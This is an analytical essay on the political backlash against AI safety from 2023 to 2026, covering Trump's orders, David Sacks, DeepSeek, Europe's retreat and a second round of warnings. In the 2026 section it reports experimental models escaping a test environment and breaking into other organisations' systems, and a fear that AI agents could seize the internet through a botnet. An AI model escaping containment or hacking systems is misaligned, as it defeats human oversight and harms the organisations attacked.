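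Trump's order still threatened SB 53, however, which was the AI safety movement's main legislative success. He told the Department of Commerce to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to "disclose or report information", and SB 53 requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents. But Trump justified the order by pointing to a law on discrimination, which may have been the more popular target among his supporters.

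### The reasons compared

| Document | Main reason | Other reasons | Extinction fears or regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican platform, July 2024 | Bias ("Radical Leftwing ideas") and growth, about equally | None | Not mentioned |
| Revocation, 20 January 2025 | None given for AI | Diversity, borders and climate, for the list as a whole | Not mentioned |
| Replacement order, 23 January 2025 | Growth and deregulation ("barriers to American AI innovation") | Bias; global dominance | Not mentioned |
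| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Growth and deregulation | Bias; authoritarian rivals | "Hand-wringing about safety"; incumbents who ask for rules |
| Renaming of the institute, June 2025 | Deregulation and censorship, in one phrase | Foreign models and standards | At most a hint ("demonstrable risks") |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Competition ("race to achieve global dominance") | Deregulation; bias | Quotes Vance on incumbents |
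| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Deregulation ("50 discordant State" standards) | Competition; bias | Not mentioned |

Every document that gives a reason for changing AI policy cites deregulation, and nearly as many cite bias. The platform doesn't mention competition, but that reason became more prominent during 2025. Only Vance discussed the fourth reason at any length.

This is evidence against the claim that the warnings caused the backlash, but politicians do not state all their motives in official documents. Most Americans were worried about AI, so an official who despised the warnings had good reason not to say so in an executive order. Officials' less formal remarks may reveal more.

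### What Sacks said

Sacks attacked the AI safety movement more often and more openly than any other official. He spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes both phrases, along with a complaint by Kratsios that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Sacks's accusation was a reply to Jack Clark, who had just published an essay about his own fear of the technology. Clark had warned in 2024 that people like him were creating an army of opponents, and by 2025 those opponents included Sacks, who was running the government's AI policy.

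If the warnings provoked anyone in the administration, it was most likely Sacks. But Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order more than a year before Sacks took office, so Sacks's anger cannot have been the reason. His anger could have influenced later decisions. The December order, for example, gave his office a say in which state laws the government should challenge.

The claim that the 2023 extinction warnings caused the backlash also requires that Sacks would have been neutral or friendly towards AI safety without them. He didn't describe a change of mind in any of these statements. As a venture capitalist, he had the same commercial reasons as Andreessen to dislike licences and liability.

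His complaint about Anthropic was also about legislation. He blamed the company for the spread of state AI laws, which he thought were hurting start-ups. Those laws would not have spread if every legislator had ignored the warnings, so he was attacking Anthropic because some still believed them. This resembles the fight over SB 1047, where the warnings created opponents by building support for costly rules.

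Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about chip exports, an issue separate from extinction. Platformer describes Sacks as a vocal supporter of looser controls on selling advanced chips to China, while Amodei had publicly supported export controls. Sacks and Anthropic would probably have been opponents even if the company had never warned about losing control of AI.

Sacks did not always act as if the dangers were invented, either. He signed the introduction to the action plan, which promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", less than three weeks before he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His attacks read more like a defence of policies he already favoured than an explanation of how he came to favour them.

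They are better evidence for the shaping version. Without the warnings, Sacks would have had no "doomers" to denounce, and he might have directed more of his anger at the supporters of laws like Colorado's. The AI Now Institute reports that other Republicans went after groups that supported bills like SB 1047, and cites Senator Ted Cruz's investigation of an AI nonprofit, announced in April 2025. Such attacks can do a small movement real harm even if federal policy would have been much the same without them.

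### Partisan reversal

A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as easily. Trump cancelled many of Biden's executive actions. In March 2025 he cancelled 19 more, partly to "end radical ideology", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Rescinds Additional Harmful Biden Executive Actions* (2025). Any prominent Biden policy was therefore at risk of being cancelled, whatever its subject.

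It is possible to put a rough number on the danger. Of the 78 documents that Trump cancelled on his first day, 67 were executive orders, and Biden had signed 162 of those. The chance that an order picked at random would be on the list was

67 / 162 ≈ 0.41

So even if Trump had picked orders at random, the order on AI would have had about a two in five chance of being cancelled that day. Many of the orders he left alone were routine or uncontroversial. The AI order was far more likely to be cancelled than the average one, because he had promised to cancel it and it contained rules against discrimination.

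Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed Biden for making AI a partisan issue. In R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the Republican platform an "unsurprising backlash" against Biden's attempt to make AI policy without Congress. That attempt "quickly politicized this issue", he said in R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, and ended bipartisan progress towards legislation. He did not call the backlash a reaction to panic, even though he had written the primer on technopanics with Weiss-Blatt two months before the platform appeared. The extinction warnings may still have contributed indirectly, if they encouraged Biden to act so quickly and so broadly.

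Partisanship explains the revocation better than it explains the policies that followed. Trump's government continued the competition cases against Google and Meta, as the AI Now Institute notes, and in April 2025 it tightened Biden's controls on chip exports. It kept or extended policies that suited its aims, which is probably also why the testing of models for weapons risks survived. In 2026 it began to consider reviewing new models before their release, an idea its officials had ridiculed when it was Biden's.

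The Democrats had also begun to emphasise competition before they lost power. The AI Now Institute points to a speech in October 2024 by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who described investment in AI as a way to stay ahead of China. A public programme to give academics computing power had meanwhile become a project for national competitiveness. But days before he left office, according to Hausenloy, Sullivan still warned that the next few years would determine whether AI "leads to catastrophe" and whether China or America would win the race. A Harris administration would probably have pursued growth and competition too, while keeping Biden's order and the word "safety".

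## Competition with China, DeepSeek and the similar turn in Europe

American officials were trying to stay ahead of China in AI before the pause letter came out. This rivalry is the strongest candidate among the independent causes that might explain the turn from AI safety. Both parties believed in it, and it can sway even people who take the extinction warnings seriously, since they may fear that China will build the dangerous machine if the United States does not. On the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made China look much closer to the United States in AI than most Americans had thought. Several European governments were also moving away from AI safety, under leaders who had little in common with Trump.

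### The race before the warnings

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. Its *Final Report* urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The commissioners wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. Several of them held senior posts at companies that stood to gain from such spending, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

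The Biden administration acted on the same concern on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, by restricting sales to China of advanced computing chips and equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens, and that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had spoken of the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2022). Both the controls and his remarks came months before the extinction warnings and did not depend on them.

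The goal became more ambitious after 2023. In November 2024 another congressional commission, the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told the Reuters journalists Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI". He also advised the head of Palantir, a software company that works for the military. But the commission itself judged that America led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power.

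The warnings may have unintentionally contributed to this recommendation. Commissioners who expect machines to surpass every human mind have accepted part of the case for worry. But they concluded that America should build such machines first, and neither of the two specific steps they proposed was about keeping them under control. ChatGPT alone could also have convinced them to take AGI seriously. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT's release.

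### How a race becomes an argument against rules

People who cite the race with China against regulation argue that a lead in AI brings military and economic power, that China is close behind, and that American rules slow down American companies but not Chinese ones. The strength of this argument depends largely on how long the rules would delay American companies. If those companies are six months ahead and a law requires one month of safety tests before each new model is released, their lead in released models falls to five months. It does not shrink again with each new model, as long as companies can work on the next one during the tests. A six-month pause in training would eliminate the whole lead. The argument is therefore much stronger against the pause letter than against testing, but politicians have used it against both.

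Chinese models can also reduce the benefit of American rules. A law that stops an American company from releasing a dangerous model achieves less if a Chinese company publishes a similar one for anyone to download, because American regulators cannot withdraw it. This objection applies even to rules that cost companies almost nothing.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released a general language model called V3 in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had built by training V3 to reason through problems in steps. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Anyone could download R1, alter it and sell products based on it. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and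 its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that the company did not release the training data.

The low cost caused the most excitement. DeepSeek had apparently trained V3 in two months for about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, gives roughly this figure as the cost of R1, but turning V3 into R1 took far less. According to the technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train an experimental version and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It spent another 5,000 chip-hours on preparing data:

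512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that comes to about $295,000. Neither this sum nor the $5.6 million includes salaries, earlier research or failed experiments, so building R1 from nothing would have cost a newcomer more than the two combined.

R1 also raised doubts about the export controls, since a Chinese company had built it despite them. Jack Clark of Anthropic told a House committee in written answers that DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before stricter controls took effect in October 2023 (Clark 2025). If so, R1 is poor evidence that the stricter controls failed. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that export controls had so far reduced China's capacity to train models by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

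### A wake-up call

R1 at first got little attention because it came out on the day of Trump's inauguration. The following weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry* (2025). On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), the largest one-day loss for any company in American history (Nusca, 2025). Investors had expected AI companies to need ever more of Nvidia's chips, and a cheap model made that less certain.

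Trump said that day that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", but that a cheaper method was good. Marc Andreessen, by then an influential Trump donor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. David Sacks wrote that Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO", because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes his post.

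Sacks exaggerated, since the order required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission. He also wrongly suggested that China left its companies alone. As Meyer notes, China had recently adopted extensive AI safety regulations.

Fear of China could plausibly have led to more regulation. In the days after the crash, legislators and technology companies called for tighter chip controls, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal standards for AI. The law firm Mintz (2025) thought DeepSeek had made it less certain that the administration would stay out of AI policy.

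### What companies asked for

In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House their advice on its action plan. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that they all had strong views but wanted different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited DeepSeek to ask for nearly opposite policies.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, conceded that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but wrote that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that such laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government to be exempt from state rules on frontier model security, and gave SB 1047 as an example. He also cited Chinese competition as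 a reason to let companies train AI on copyrighted work. Google and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, also supported federal preemption of state laws, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's researchers had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording showed that the user meant harm. They did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security directly, but they expected later models would be. Anthropic (2025) therefore asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build up its ability to test American and foreign models, and extend chip controls to the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It also said that testing should become compulsory if evidence showed critical risks.

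Both companies' positions largely predated R1. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months earlier, and Dario Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in 2023. Thierer, who had criticised Biden's approach to AI in 2024, cited DeepSeek in testimony to the House in 2025. Non-profits adapted their language too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) offered ways to "deny advantages to adversaries" as well as to build trust in American AI. They all gained a new argument from DeepSeek, but there is no sign that it changed their views.

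### Whether DeepSeek changed American policy

DeepSeek cannot have started the US government's turn. Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump repealed it on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the markets crashed. His replacement order, which aimed for "global AI dominance", came on 23 January, still four days before the crash. The Lexington Institute's commentary *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* attributes the change to competition in its headline, but its text describes the repeal as "fulfilling a campaign pledge".

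DeepSeek may still have hardened the policy, since officials cited competition with China as a reason more often as 2025 went on. The race also gave the administration a reason to go beyond repealing Biden's order and attack state laws, as OpenAI had asked. Yet the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws that summer, so alarm about China did not win over even a Republican Congress. JD Vance's speech in Paris, two weeks after the crash, also fits this explanation poorly, because he did not name China.

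Sacks kept using the race argument long after DeepSeek had left the headlines. In January 2026 he said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states", America could lose the race, Fortune (2026) reports. That July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a web programming test at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks attacked bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race".

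Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets his post as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be allowed to block models that failed independent safety tests. In a statement, he also complained of "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

Sacks now treated an impressive Chinese model as proof that regulation was dangerous, a year after he had treated the disappointing release of GPT-5 as proof that the doomers were wrong. He opposed regulation after both releases, so neither can explain his opposition.

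### How the same rivalry supports safety rules

The chip controls are among the strictest rules any government has imposed on AI. They limit access to computing power, as many AI safety advocates want to do, but they apply only to America's rivals. Trump's first administration began restricting semiconductors, and Biden's went further. Companies that oppose state safety laws because they say such laws would help China usually justify this much larger intervention in their market by arguing that it slows only China.

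Rivalry can also justify rules for American companies. A stolen model would let China benefit from chips it was not allowed to buy, so Anthropic asked for stronger security at American laboratories. The commission that Schmidt led justified safety work on the grounds that military officers would not use systems they could not trust. It recommended more testing, and wanted Russia and China to join the United States in promising that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A chapter of its report, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, also called for regular talks with China about new technologies. Biden later reached an agreement with Xi Jinping on limiting AI in nuclear decisions, according to Kraus.

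Trump's action plan described AI as a race but also included tests for weapons risks, and Anthropic welcomed its emphasis on "strengthening safety testing". The people most worried about China sometimes opposed Sacks too. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he had to defend himself against critics who wanted a harder line, and said, "I consider myself to be a China hawk".

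Fear of China therefore explains why the government wanted powerful AI quickly, but not why it chose to pursue it by removing rules. Officials equally afraid of China could have chosen compulsory testing and tighter chip controls. Commercial interests and a general dislike of regulation probably had more influence on that choice. The campaign against ideological bias had little to do with China.

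### Britain, France and the European Union

Britain had done more than any other government to promote the warnings, by hosting the Bletchley summit. In December 2024, Leicht still described Britain as an exception to the turn against AI safety. Two months later, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". By then, the government had also published a plan for AI's opportunities while repeatedly delaying an AI law. As in the United States, officials dropped work on bias but kept the work closest to the extinction warnings, and the institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

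France changed its position earlier. In the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, it had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves, so that European firms could have a voice in "the global race of AI". Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and Emmanuel Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

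France had proposed including general-purpose models in the Act a year before the 2023 warnings, and changed its mind when it had a company to protect. The early proposal weakens Techdirt's claim that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute got these models into the Act, though he may have helped to keep them there.

Macron's government also hosted the February 2025 summit at which Vance spoke. Investment and economic opportunity replaced safety as the main theme, and one commentator jokingly called it the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit". France had begun planning the summit well before Trump's election. The American and British governments refused to sign the closing statement, which discussed AI ethics.

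In the rest of the EU, the complaint was mostly about economic growth. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that regulatory barriers were "particularly onerous in the tech sector". Weiss-Blatt quotes this as a sign that Europe regretted listening to the AI panic, but Draghi was writing about technology companies in general, which also have to obey older European laws on privacy and competition.

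The European Commission withdrew its AI liability directive in the first half of 2025. The directive was meant to make it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022, so it too predated the warnings. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, by up to 16 months. These have much less to do with extinction than the rules for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply that August.

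| Step | Date | Trump's position at the time | Main reason given or likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy oppose rules for general-purpose models | Late 2023 | Out of office | European companies such as Mistral |
| Draghi criticises technology regulation | September 2024 | Candidate | Weak growth and competitiveness |
| France changes the summit's theme | Planned before November 2024 | Candidate | Investment |
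| Britain renames its institute | February 2025 | President | Security |
| Commission withdraws the liability directive | First half of 2025 | President | Competitiveness |
| Commission proposes delaying the AI Act | November 2025 | President | Cost to companies |

### What a shared turn implies

American party politics alone can't easily explain similar changes in such different countries. Labour governed Britain, and Macron was a centrist. European officials talked about growth, investment and falling behind America and China, and said little about doomers or effective altruists. The causal version predicts the strongest backlash in Britain, but Britain turned later and less far than France, which fits the shaping or pretext version better.

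The turn may also have been partly a return to normal. Attention to a new danger often fades without a backlash against the people who warned of it. G7 leaders wrote mostly about the benefits of AI from 2016 to 2018, paid much more attention to its risks after ChatGPT appeared, and in 2025 issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

However, these countries did not make their decisions independently. The Trump administration lobbied against the AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign technology rules, and Kraus considers its influence a major reason for the retreat. When several governments give way to the same pressure, their decisions provide little more evidence than one government's would. The French decision of 2023 and Draghi's report are better evidence, because both came before Trump's election.

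Even in the French case, the warnings cannot be ruled out as a cause, because Mistral's rise, the boom that followed ChatGPT and the two open letters all came in the same year, and every large democracy experienced all three. There is also no good measure of how much French or British officials heard about extinction, or whether it irritated them. The retreat was also far from complete. In the same period, California passed 18 new AI laws, Texas passed one, and several governments' institutes tested models together.

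## The second round of warnings in 2026

A second round of extinction warnings came in September 2026. If such warnings create opponents, this round should have created more. Within a week, President Trump was calling fear of an AI takeover a hoax. But in the months before, his administration had begun to do some of what AI safety advocates had long asked for, and two weeks after the hoax remark he signed a safety accord with the AI companies.

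### A change of policy in the spring

The change started with Mythos, a model that Anthropic let about 50 companies try in the spring of 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that officials saw it as a danger to national security. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, and officials were discussing a formal review of new models before their release. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was to carry out the reviews.

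These officials had little reason to trust Anthropic. David Sacks had accused it of fearmongering, and the Pentagon was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk" because it would not agree to "all lawful use" of its models. But Anthropic's bad reputation did not make officials ignore the danger, because they could check it for themselves without trusting the company. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

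The danger was hacking, not extinction, and the administration had not changed its mind about regulation in general. It was still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety and transparency.

In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. Sam Altman had proposed licensing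 to the Senate three years earlier, and Republicans had since treated the idea as a plot by large companies.

### The letter, the resignation and the essay

That summer, OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

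Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One colleague, Evan Hubinger, leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI under human control. He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

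Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that people were more willing to listen because they were already angry about data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose only in February and March 2026. He also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the higher view count is not evidence that Coxon's warning was better founded than Leike's.

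Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI incident had convinced him that a group of AI agents with similar faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Like his 2023 warning about biological weapons, this one concerns what AI will be able to do by a given date, in this case September 2027.

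Amodei's plan had three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, and in October it announced that it had given six employees of the nonprofit METR this kind of access.

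Amodei was not asking for a halt to training, and he thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument supports critics' claim that the pause letter came too early to be useful, but he did not say that asking for a pause had cost anyone credibility.

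By Monday 14 September, Musk, who had signed the pause letter, and Altman, who had opposed a pause, had both echoed his call.

### Trump's "Hoax Buster" posts

Trump responded with six posts on his social network, Truth Social, that Monday. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" was wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) adds that he called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

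The warnings evidently prompted these posts, which came two days after Amodei's essay and were partly about him. It is less clear that the warnings changed what Trump wanted. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as an accelerationist from the start, drawn to AI by the race with China, the building of data centres and a booming stock market. In Basu's view, Trump had since come to see the boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Trump has also used the word "hoax" of his impeachments, the Epstein files and Americans' complaints about the cost of living, so his use of it here is weak evidence of any particular grievance against AI safety. An opponent's use of "doomer" is weak evidence for much the same reason.

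Trump's argument also contradicted what his own advisers had said. He asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". JD Vance and Sacks had said for more than a year that AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. Rules can ruin some firms and protect others, but the administration was now explaining the same behaviour in opposite ways to reach the same conclusion, as we would expect if the pretext version of the backlash argument is correct.

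Trump's choice of target also suggests that moderate wording doesn't protect people from attack. He singled out Amodei, whose company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, rather than Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders had made a far more drastic demand than Amodei, saying he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

The Pentagon's technology office joined in by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026). In an October reply, the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the movement,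 mentions an internal memo circulating in the White House that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", a reference to their concern for animals (Singer, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, 2026).

The complaint about shrimp ties the warnings to an unpopular group, as earlier critics had done with FTX and the OpenAI board, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics of the attacks considered them a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

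Some of the hostility came from people with other aims. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has spent decades trying to build AGI, thought Coxon's fear was sincere. But he argued that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company, and had timed his exit with the help of a network experienced in handling the media (Goertzel, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026). Coxon's earlier beliefs matter because a convert would be more persuasive than a long-time believer. By Goertzel's account, though, Coxon also left two months before he would have received his shares, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote a company or a cause.

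Dave Karpf, who writes about the manifestos of technology executives, objected to Amodei from the opposite direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to police itself, least of all led by a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. Like the critics on the left in 2023, he was hostile to those issuing the warnings and wanted stricter rules.

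### Who posted the attacks

In a study published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the criticism on X. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to be more careful and open, so he is a party to the dispute.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often the accounts used each one every day. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

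Versions of all nine had long existed, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes the sudden interest in METR to Amodei's essay, which named it as a possible evaluator. Many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included the super PAC network Leading the Future, its investor Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election. Johnston replies that the accusation applies at least as well to the people making it, though he concedes that many well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI.

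The spikes are good evidence that the warnings set off the attacks, but they do not measure how much more hostile people became. Many people were talking about AI that week, and if posts about AI and attacks on AI safety both rose tenfold, attacks would make up the same share of the conversation as before. Ruling this out would require comparing the attacks with the total number of posts about AI, or with posts in favour of AI safety.

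Johnston's choice of accounts also limits what he can say about who was responsible. Suppose that 40 accounts with industry ties each posted 100 attacks, while 4,000 people with no such ties each posted one. Each group would have produced 4,000 attacks, but a search for the most active accounts would find only the first group. Even within his sample, some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry. He names Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a commentator on the left who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

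Shared ties also do not prove a coordinated campaign, because people with the same investments and political friends often say the same things in the same week without instructions. Payments, a leaked briefing or identical wording posted within minutes would be better evidence of coordination.

If the warnings caused a backlash, AI safety should have gained new opponents, and Johnston's list offers little evidence that it did. Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Sacks had all been fighting AI regulation for at least a year. The commentators without industry ties are the most likely to be new opponents, but confirming this would require someone with Johnston's data to count how many of the accounts first attacked AI safety after 8 September.

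### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House and signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and appoint a committee of its board to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

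Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Earlier the same day he had promised not to support calls for "guardrails", but the text says that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after that summer's hacking incidents.

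The accord was a small concession, but an odd one for a president to make about something he called a hoax. He could have left the companies to make their own promises. He also agreed with Xi Jinping in late September on a channel for handling AI incidents, though he said he had not wanted to do more because America was ahead.

Anthropic went further on its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and its control over the model. No laboratory had paused in 2023. Amodei (2026) announced the delay at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

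### The two rounds compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Rapid progress, and arguments about machines nobody had built | Models that had broken into real systems, and faster progress |
| Who gave the warnings | Scientists, campaigners and chief executives | More than 1,100 employees, a researcher who resigned, and chief executives who wanted to slow down |
| Opposition | Andreessen's essay a week after the extinction statement; industry super PACs more than two years later | Trump's posts six days after the resignation; super PACs and advocacy groups already in place |
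| Policy | Compulsory reports to the government under Biden, which Trump cancelled | Early access to models from the spring; a voluntary accord in September |

The second round of warnings had better evidence, since AI companies were now publishing accounts of what their own models had done. This seems to have mattered to listeners who did not trust the people giving the warnings, including the conservatives in Engagious' dial tests. Within about two days of Coxon's posts, Ted Cruz, who had announced an investigation of an AI nonprofit the year before, called the risk "scary as hell". If the first round had permanently discredited the subject, he should have been among the last to say this. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

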